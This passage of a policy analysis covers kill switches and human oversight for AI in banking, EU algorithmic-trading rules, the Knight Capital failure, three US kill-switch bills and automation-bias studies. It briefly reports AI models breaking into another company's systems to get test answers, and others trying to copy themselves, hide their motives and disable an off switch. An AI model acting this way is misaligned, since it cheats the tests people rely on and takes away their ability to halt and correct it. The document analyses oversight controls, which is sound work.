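The 2026 guidance contains much less about stopping a model. When a model's performance deteriorates, a bank may consider recalibrating or redeveloping it, or applying an overlay, which is an adjustment that people make to its output. In the example of the 300 defaults, the bank could multiply every predicted default rate by 1.5. An overlay changes many outputs by the same method, so it helps an applicant whose file contains a mistake less than an override would. The guidance has no passage on tracking individual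 overrides and no equivalent of the 2011 advice to reject a model with severe faults.

A bank can still reject a model, but a reviewer who wants to stop a profitable one can no longer cite current guidance that tells the bank to reject it.

The agencies also changed their treatment of supplier models. They acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still want the bank to understand the model's design and performance, have it validated, and monitor its results. They do not repeat the 2011 advice on planning for a supplier's withdrawal, though guidance on suppliers partly covers that subject.

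The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, but in the short term that probably matters less than fifteen years of habit. Large banks already have validation teams and standard questions for suppliers, and dismantling them would also have costs.

### Generative AI and agents are outside the guidance

The largest change is a footnote that excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as paying invoices. The agencies exclude both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as one that estimates an applicant's chance of default.

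The reason has some merit, because formal guidance on agents could be out of date within months. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the supervisors' work, AI was advancing much faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules. But principles such as independent review and limits on use do not depend on a particular technology. The agencies could have applied them to agents without settling the technical details, rather than leave banks with the least official advice on the systems they know least about.

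The agencies had reason to expect banks to use these systems. The OCC expected that banks might consider using them more for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In the same report, the OCC warned that such systems were hard to explain, vulnerable to corrupted data and difficult to validate.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. An opinion article in the same newspaper, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that a system's exclusion from the guidance does not remove a bank's obligation to deal with its risks. This is a correct reading of the footnote, under which banks should use their existing risk management and governance practices to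 determine the controls for excluded systems. Consumer protection law, guidance on suppliers and the ban on unsafe practices also still apply.

In April 2026 the OCC said that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. The agencies appear not to have published it by early December. A request for information gathers views but imposes no duties. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that supervisors should assess whether their guidance was fit for the future.

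### What examiners ask about AI

Examiners began asking about controls for stopping AI systems before the agencies had written anything about them. Three sources told the Daily Record in June that supervisors were asking banks whether they had "kill switches" for AI systems and who had the authority to intervene. One source said AI came up in every examination. Supervisors also asked about contingency plans, suppliers' subcontractors, and how a bank would leave a supplier after a safety breach. At that stage, supervisors were gathering information and did not restrict particular uses.

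By October, banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks, according to six people interviewed for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI after a recent executive order. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. The OCC prepared it with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it. Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse increase. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

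Under the OCC framework summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document before deployment what an agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and when people must review or suspend it. A person may approve each action in advance, or monitor the agent with "authority and practical ability to intervene". For more autonomous or consequential uses, the bank may also document and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, continue operating and repair the damage.

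The emphasis on practical ability and testing is useful because a bank can have an impressive shutdown procedure that nobody has tried. But the framework lists things a bank "may" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves and says it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. A bank's compliance staff will probably read it anyway, since it shows what an examiner might ask.

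State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), published the same month, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. They plausibly have the tools to ask questions, but it is less clear what they can do about a poor answer when no text defines a good one, such as by stating how quickly a bank must be able to halt an agent.

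Many banks do not seem to have a good answer yet. According to CIMCON, a supplier of risk-management software, 72% of 230 banking professionals surveyed by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, named either kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures as the area in which they were least prepared. The headline of Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates this finding, because a bank's least-prepared area may still be adequate. The combined figure also does not show how many respondents chose kill-switch protocols.

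Two Wolters Kluwer employees, Duffus and May (2026), add that a kill switch depends on a named person with the authority to use it and on supplier contracts that grant that authority. They also say that many banks have no current inventory of where their AI runs, which leaves them unable to stop any system they don't know about.

### Leaving a supplier

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) is the guidance closest to a purchasing rule. It covers suppliers of all kinds, including suppliers of generative and agentic AI, which the model-risk guidance excludes. RegReport's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023) lists the interagency guidance's stages as planning, choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring and termination.

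The agencies advise banks to consider termination while negotiating the contract. A contract might let the bank leave promptly without prohibitive expense, give it enough notice to move the work elsewhere, and state who pays for the transition. It should also provide for the return or destruction of the bank's data. When the relationship ends, the bank can transfer the activity to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop doing it, and it needs the people and money for whichever it chooses.

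These terms help a bank discontinue a product, but they do not give it a way to override or halt the product. They also work slowly. A bank might need six months to replace a credit model, and during that time it must either keep using the faulty one or have staff assess applications by hand.

The 2023 guidance was still current in early December 2026, but the agencies plan to rescind it. On 11 September they and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement. They considered the existing text too detailed and wanted to move away from "process-driven approaches", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Like the 2023 guidance, the replacement would not be binding. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated activities. In November the agencies extended the comment period to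 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Small banks may gain little from either version. A community bank typically runs its accounts on software from a core provider and may have too little negotiating power to change the terms. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) describes this as a dependency risk that regulators have begun to recognise. If the core provider adds an AI feature, the bank may be unable to refuse it without replacing the system that holds its customers' accounts.

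As adopted in 2022, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to have an exit strategy for any digital service they contract for that supports a critical or important function. The act has applied since 17 January 2025, and a hosted AI product would normally count as a digital service. The bank must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

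DORA also requires that banks be able to end a contract in certain circumstances, including when the supplier commits a significant breach or shows evident weaknesses in managing technology risk. For critical or important functions, the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This protects a bank from losing its payment system overnight, but a bank that wants to be able to quickly stop an agent that is making mistakes has to ask for that separately.

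A European bank is in a stronger position to negotiate exit terms than an American bank under the US guidance, because it can tell a supplier that it cannot legally sign without them. The American bank can say only that its examiners like to see them.

### Supervisors that include newer AI

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Its definition of a model covers qualitative as well as numerical outputs, so it can include a system that produces text. The PRA expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for model risk and to consider restricting a model's use when reviewers find significant deficiencies. These expectations are close to the 2011 American ones on suspension, and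 SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23, which applies to banks and insurers, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and covers every stage from a model's design through review, deployment and monitoring to decommissioning. Like the PRA, OSFI treats stopping a model mainly as a decision about whether and how to keep using it.

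In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. The proposals include human oversight, controls on suppliers' AI and an inventory of the AI each institution uses. MAS took comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed to give institutions twelve months to adapt after issuing the final text, so that period would end no earlier than the end of January 2027.

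These supervisors included newer AI even though it changes quickly, which weakens the American argument for leaving it out. They did this by keeping their expectations general. A British or Canadian bank is expected to assign an owner to its AI agent, review it and have a way to retire it, but the bank must still work out for itself how to halt the agent safely.

### A credit model and a payments agent

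Suppose a US national bank with $50 billion in assets buys a machine-learning model that estimates each loan applicant's chance of default. The April guidance covers the model. Before launch, the bank asks the supplier how it built the model, then tests the model on the bank's own past loans. After a year, the bank counts 300 defaults where the model had predicted 200.

The bank applies the overlay of 1.5, which raises one applicant's predicted default rate from 4% to 6%. The bank's limit is 5%, so it refuses the loan. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has just repaid another debt can still override the refusal. If the errors are concentrated among new customers, the bank can restrict the model to existing ones. If these measures fail, it returns to its old scoring method and ends the contract. The bank has little need for a halt control, because most applications can wait a day.

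The following year the bank buys an agent that reads business customers' invoices and pays them, at a rate of 600 payments an hour. One morning it starts paying some invoices twice, and staff take 15 minutes to notice and act. By then it has sent another 150 payments, and recovering a duplicate payment may require the recipient's cooperation. Neither an overlay nor a contract that allows termination with 90 days' notice would help here.

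Stopping the agent abruptly also has risks. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, writes that pulling an AI system out of live payments without a fallback is itself an operational incident. Customers may miss their own deadlines, and staff may not know which payments have already gone out. Meghji recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it completely.

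For this agent, an automatic alert could reduce the rate to 60 payments an hour as soon as two payments matched. The agent would then send 15 payments in the same 15 minutes instead of 150. The bank could also hold every payment above $10,000 for approval. It should build these limits into its own payment system so that they work even if the supplier does not respond.

| | Bought-in credit model | Payments agent |
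|---|---|---|
| Main US text | April 2026 model-risk guidance | OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 |
| Check before use | Validation, generally before first use | Documented purpose and permissions; testing suited to the stakes |
| Correcting outputs | Overlays and adjustments | Human approval, or monitoring with the power to intervene |
| Suspending use | Limits on use, as one possible control | Documented conditions for suspension, with tested fallbacks |
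| Halting | Not mentioned | Examiners ask about kill switches |
| Leaving the supplier | 2023 third-party guidance | 2023 third-party guidance |

The agencies have addressed the credit model in guidance to banks but the payments agent only in notes for examiners, although the agent can do more damage within hours. The bank's purchasing team would do well to write the missing requirements itself. These could specify who may halt the agent and how quickly, what happens to payments in progress, and how the supplier will prove that the halt works before the bank accepts the product. A European bank buying the same agent for a critical payment service would also need a tested exit plan under DORA.

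## Laws that name a kill function

EU law on algorithmic trading is the clearest case of a law that requires a way to halt software. Trading firms use software to decide when to send buy or sell orders, at what price and in what quantity, often faster than a person could follow. The law specifies what a firm must be able to cancel, and calls the control a "kill functionality". By comparison, the EU AI Act accepts a stop button or something similar, and US guidance on bank models doesn't mention halting a model.

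### What a European trading firm must be able to cancel

The European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, in July 2016, and it has applied since 3 January 2018. Article 12 requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", meaning that it can immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it connects to. An unexecuted order is an offer that nobody has accepted yet. If a firm has offered to buy 1,000 shares at €20 and other traders have sold it 400, the kill functionality must be able to cancel the order for the remaining 600, but it doesn't affect the 400 shares the firm now owns.

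The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise, a firm with one faulty algorithm among fifty would have to cancel all its orders or guess which ones came from that algorithm.

RTS 6 lets the firm decide who may use the kill function, but its compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at any time to contact someone who does. The firm also needs a policy on when to use it, a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain.

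Once a year the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill functionality, can handle heavy traffic. It runs the tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Because the tests must not affect live trading, they can show that the design works under load, but not that the live control is connected correctly.

Other controls in RTS 6 act before a person could. The firm's software must block orders that exceed set limits on price, value or volume. If a strategy has executed a set number of times in a row, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event.

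Article 4 is the most important provision for buyers. A firm that buys or outsources trading software remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, and must have enough knowledge and documentation to do so. It can't excuse a missing cancel function by blaming the supplier. The AI Act divides responsibility between supplier and buyer, but RTS 6 puts all of it on the buyer, so buyers have good reason to refuse a product that can't cancel its own orders.

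A companion regulation also requires trading venues to have a kill functionality. If a firm's systems fail and it can't delete its orders, it can ask the venue to delete them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) is less specific about stopping and does not mention a kill switch. The commission adopted it in November 2010, and it took full effect a year later. Brokers with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and reject orders that look erroneous or duplicated. A broker may buy these controls from an independent supplier but must keep them under its own direct and exclusive control. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

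Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, was subject to this rule when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function, called Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

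The router was meant to split each customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had filled the total. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending small orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders.

Knight had received a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

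Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market, resulting in more than 4 million trades of over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Investors rescued the company within days, and a rival merged with it in 2013.

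The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost at once. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block new orders. Its tool for monitoring positions relied on people watching a screen. Knight also had no procedures for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

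Without such procedures, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made matters worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

A control that did only what Article 12 of RTS 6 requires would not have saved Knight. The firm's orders were executing very quickly, so there would have been few open orders to cancel, and the router would have kept sending more. Knight needed a way to block new orders, either automatically at a limit or through a person with the authority to disconnect the router before looking for the cause. RTS 6 covers this separately from the kill functionality, through its order limits, cap on repeated executions and shutdown plans.

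### Whether the law led or followed

| Date | Development | Force |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | The Futures Industry Association, a trade body, recommends that exchanges offer a "kill button" | Voluntary |
| November 2010 | The SEC adopts the Market Access Rule, with order limits but no kill switch | Binding |
| May 2012 | EU supervisors' guidelines on automated trading start to apply | Guidance |
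| August 2012 | Knight's router fails | |
| October 2012 | Firms and exchanges discuss kill switches at an SEC roundtable | Voluntary |
| March 2015 | FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, suggests that firms be able to disable an algorithm quickly | Guidance |
| January 2018 | RTS 6 starts to apply in the EU | Binding |

The kill switch began as an industry idea. The futures association wanted it largely for clearing firms, which have to cover a customer's trades if the customer can't pay, and so could lose money from somebody else's runaway algorithm. After Knight's failure, US exchanges began to offer optional kill switches. The EU made them compulsory almost eight years after the association recommended them.

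The law required order limits before at least one large firm had fully adopted them. When Knight's router failed, the Market Access Rule had been in full effect for eight months, but Knight still had no working limit at the last point before its orders reached the market.

Knight's case also counts against the view that self-interest is enough. The firm stood to lose its own money, and it had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes. Knight fixed that system, partly by making it stop quoting after a trade, but according to the SEC it did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Neither the rule nor the earlier loss led Knight to build a halt for its router. One firm's failure can't show what most firms would have done, but it suggests why a legislator might turn a sensible voluntary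 control into a duty.

### Why halting works for orders

A legislator can write a precise rule about cancelling orders because each unexecuted order has a number, a price, a quantity and a place in a venue's records. The firm sends a standard message to cancel the order, and the venue confirms the cancellation or replies that the trade has already happened. Nobody has to work out why the algorithm placed the order. The firm can rehearse the procedure with simulated orders and measure how long it takes.

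Cancelling an order also does little damage, since nobody has a right to a trade that has not taken place, but it can leave a firm exposed to losses. For example, a firm may have bought shares in one market and be waiting to sell matching contracts in another to protect itself against a fall in price. If it cancels the sell order, it still holds the shares but lacks that protection. This is why RTS 6 also requires a plan for the positions left behind.

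### An agent with work under way

Few of these conditions hold for an AI agent that does varied work. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The agent mistakes a count of boxes for a count of single parts and concludes that the factory is about to run out. By the time a manager notices, it has placed 30 orders, and suppliers have accepted 18 of them. It has also cancelled two other purchases to free up money, rewritten next week's production schedule, and asked a second agent to book lorries.

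The 12 orders that suppliers haven't accepted are most like unexecuted trades, but no standard message withdraws them all, and each supplier may have its own procedure. The 18 accepted orders are probably contracts. As with the city's housing agent, a halt doesn't undo anything the agent has finished, and it has to reach the second agent too.

The manufacturer can still borrow several controls from trading. It could make the agent send every order, email and schedule change through a gateway, which is software of the manufacturer's own that can refuse them all. The gateway would record which agent had asked for each action, as RTS 6 requires for orders, and would block new purchases above a daily total. Staff could test it every month by sending it many fake orders at once. A rule could define this kind of halt almost as precisely as RTS 6 does, by requiring a company to start refusing all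 the agent's new actions within a set number of seconds and to list everything the agent has started.

The comparison with trading is weaker for the second half of that rule. The gateway can list the actions, but someone who knows the business has to decide what to do about each one. Limits are also harder to set. A daily cap of $50,000 makes sense for purchases, but a numerical limit can't screen out an email that makes a foolish promise to a supplier.

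Some AI systems may also resist being stopped, which Knight's faulty router did not. Semafor reports that capable AI models have tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A gateway that the agent can't alter is therefore much safer than telling the agent to stop.

### Three bills in Congress

In July 2026 the US AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Within about two months, members of Congress introduced three bills on stopping AI.

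The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. In the text that Lieu published, it applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others, and together with their affiliates earn at least $500 million a year from it. In practice these are mostly the largest developers. A software company that builds a very successful product on someone else's model could also qualify, but a business that only uses AI in its own work would not.

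These companies would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider requiring milder steps as well, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

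Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the department could order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, but the bill's text requires the department to first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. An AI trading system losing money at Knight's average rate would reach $100 million in about ten minutes.

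Other kinds of incident require no harm. They include an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding an action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. The last could cover many ordinary failures, so its effect would depend heavily on how sparingly the department applied it.

The bill might not have covered the incident that gave it momentum. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models were being tested. The government could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the models broke into another company's systems. But the bill also applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, so whether it covers a model still in development is debatable.

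A company that receives an order must carry it out even while it appeals. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department then has five days to reply. If the department doesn't reply, the request counts as denied and the company can go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. DW, the German broadcaster, points out that the arrangement would still depend on private companies to cooperate, since they would operate the switch.

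The AI Emergency Button Act would also leave the decision to use a kill switch to companies. Its Senate sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, says it would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave the company that develops the system responsible for using it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

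Paul's concern about open-ended mandates is reasonable. One way to address it is to define the action that must stop, as RTS 6 does. Another is to set a threshold like the $100 million one in Lieu's bill, which would exclude most medical software. But a prescription checker that runs on a large developer's model would still stop working if the developer shut that model down, so the doctors Paul mentions might be affected even if they had no duty of their own.

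The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the three aimed mainly at organisations that use AI. Within a year of enactment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have to publish standards for controlling AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, the standards would help organisations keep an inventory of every agent on their systems, verify who built each one, monitor it in real time, and revoke its access or actions "at any time". By revoking access, a buyer can stop an agent without the supplier's help.

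The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. An Axios report, reposted in the Office of Congressman Mike Lawler's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), says the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Gottheimer's release goes further and says contractors and agencies would both have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, security companies that could sell products for this purpose. Their support is some evidence that the standards are workable, but weaker evidence that buyers are asking for them.

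| Bill | Who must be able to stop what | On whose order | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies: output, access, accounts or the whole system | The company's own decision, or Homeland Security's after an incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models: the model | The company's own decision | Blocked from fast-track passage in the Senate on 16 September; House version introduced on 24 September |
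| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agencies and federal contractors, and others voluntarily: an agent's access and actions | The organisation that uses the agent | Introduced in the House in September |

None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. In August, Lieu was pressing for his bill to pass this year (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who should trigger such a switch, what it should shut off and when using it would be justified. The objection is strongest against the Emergency Button Act as Kennedy describes it. Lieu's bill specifies all three, though its criteria for when using the switch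 is justified are very broad.

### When the supplier pulls the plug

A kill switch held by the developer protects the public from a dangerous model, much as a trading venue's kill functionality protects the market from a firm whose trading has gone wrong. But the developer's customers could lose, without warning, a service they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) and McEachran's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) both raise this concern, and McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

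An insurer might receive 5,000 enquiries a day and have an AI agent answer 4,000 of them. If Homeland Security ordered the developer to shut down the underlying model, the insurer's staff could still handle 1,000 a day. If the developer took the full 48 hours to appeal and the department took the full five days to reply, the insurer would have a backlog of 28,000 enquiries by the time of the reply, and the appeal might still fail.

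Lieu's bill offers the insurer little help. Only the company that received the order can appeal it. That company must tell users about the order and how it might affect them, but only after the order has arrived and only "to the extent practicable." If the developer chooses to shut the model down without an order, the bill doesn't require it to notify customers. The insurer also couldn't easily learn of trouble in advance, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic incident reports from freedom of information laws.

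The insurer would therefore have to seek protection in its contract. It would want its supplier to pass on any warning within, say, an hour, including warnings of halts the developer chooses to make. The supplier can't promise that the service will survive a government order, but it can agree to stop charging during the outage, hand over a list of unfinished cases, and help move the work elsewhere.

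A fallback is more useful than any of these promises, but it has to be independent. The same order might cover an earlier version of the model, and a second product is no use as a backup if it runs on the same model. The insurer should ask both suppliers which models they use, then test the fallback on a normal working day to see how many enquiries it can handle.

The bill could also unintentionally help buyers, because developers would have to build a way to suspend a single account to comply. The insurer could then ask for a contractual right to have its own account suspended on request, which would stop its agent without affecting anyone else's. One supporter quoted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". The supporter is promoting the bill, but the prediction is more plausible if customers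 can request the shutdown themselves. An insurer with a tested fallback can also more easily make that request early, before the agent sends more wrong answers.

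## Whether required human oversight gives real control

A rule requiring an override or stop control protects people only if the control exists, someone notices when it is needed and uses it, and it works before the harm is done.

Suppose a benefits tool wrongly refuses 100 claims in a month. Caseworkers can change 90 of those refusals, notice half of the mistakes they can change, and correct four fifths of the ones they notice before the claimants' rent is due. That helps 36 people. If caseworkers could change all 100 refusals, the number would rise only to 40, whereas if they noticed 70% of the mistakes they can already change, it would rise to about 50.

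Most rules concentrate on whether the control exists, which is the easiest condition to check because an inspector can see the button on the screen. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains that regulators can test documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against set standards, but that effective human oversight is hard to assess with traditional compliance tests. Even a working control may be given to the wrong person. In Michigan, the official who led debt collection had no power to stop it.

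### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Experiments on automation bias show that even experts can find it hard to notice an AI's mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts assessed 20 images alone, then assessed them again after a two-week break, this time with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

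The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but it also led some of them to abandon correct answers. This happened at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical fields. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

Researchers often measure the weight a person gives to advice by dividing the change in their answer by the gap between their first answer and the advice. If a pathologist says 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, she has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as reliable as she is. But if the true figure is 30%, her answer is now wrong by ten points because of the AI. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

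The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if that took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An employer that requires a written reason for every override but only a click for every acceptance is probably discouraging the corrections it wants.

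More accurate systems can make overseers less attentive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who has checked 300 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. A buyer may still have fewer errors in total with a very accurate tool, but it should not count on its staff to catch the ones that remain.

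AI recommendations can change which errors people make even when overall accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence participants needed before they said yes, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. If "yes" means accusing a claimant of fraud, an office could make as many errors as before but accuse more innocent claimants and miss fewer frauds.

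The European Commission's in-house research body, the Joint Research Centre, tested professionals who make the kinds of decisions the AI Act covers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, either adding up numbers or deciding how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

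Of these professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. This last group followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

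The researchers had told participants that relying on the discriminatory AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality affected each grade. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, which is a vaguer warning than the one participants received. The result suggests that awareness alone may do little.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified and the fifth was unqualified, but participants' choices followed the bias in the advice.

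### When people overrule a machine that is right

The professionals in the Commission's experiment also often ignored useful advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

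People could resist the AI this much and still absorb its bias because many of the choices were close, so a weak influence was enough to turn a mild preference for women into a mild preference for men. The participants earned only about €5 each on average, and a manager who has to work with the person hired might take more care.

Overriding a correct output can be as deadly as failing to override a wrong one. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

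The number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight because some overrides introduce errors. Suppose an office uses a tool that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Its overseers correct 60 of those errors but wrongly change 90 of the 900 correct outputs. The office ends up with 130 errors, 30 more than if nobody had intervened. At this error rate, oversight reduces total errors only if overseers correct wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which they wrongly change correct ones. This total counts all errors equally, however, and an office might reasonably accept more wrongful payments in return for fewer wrongful refusals.

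### Green's case against oversight policies

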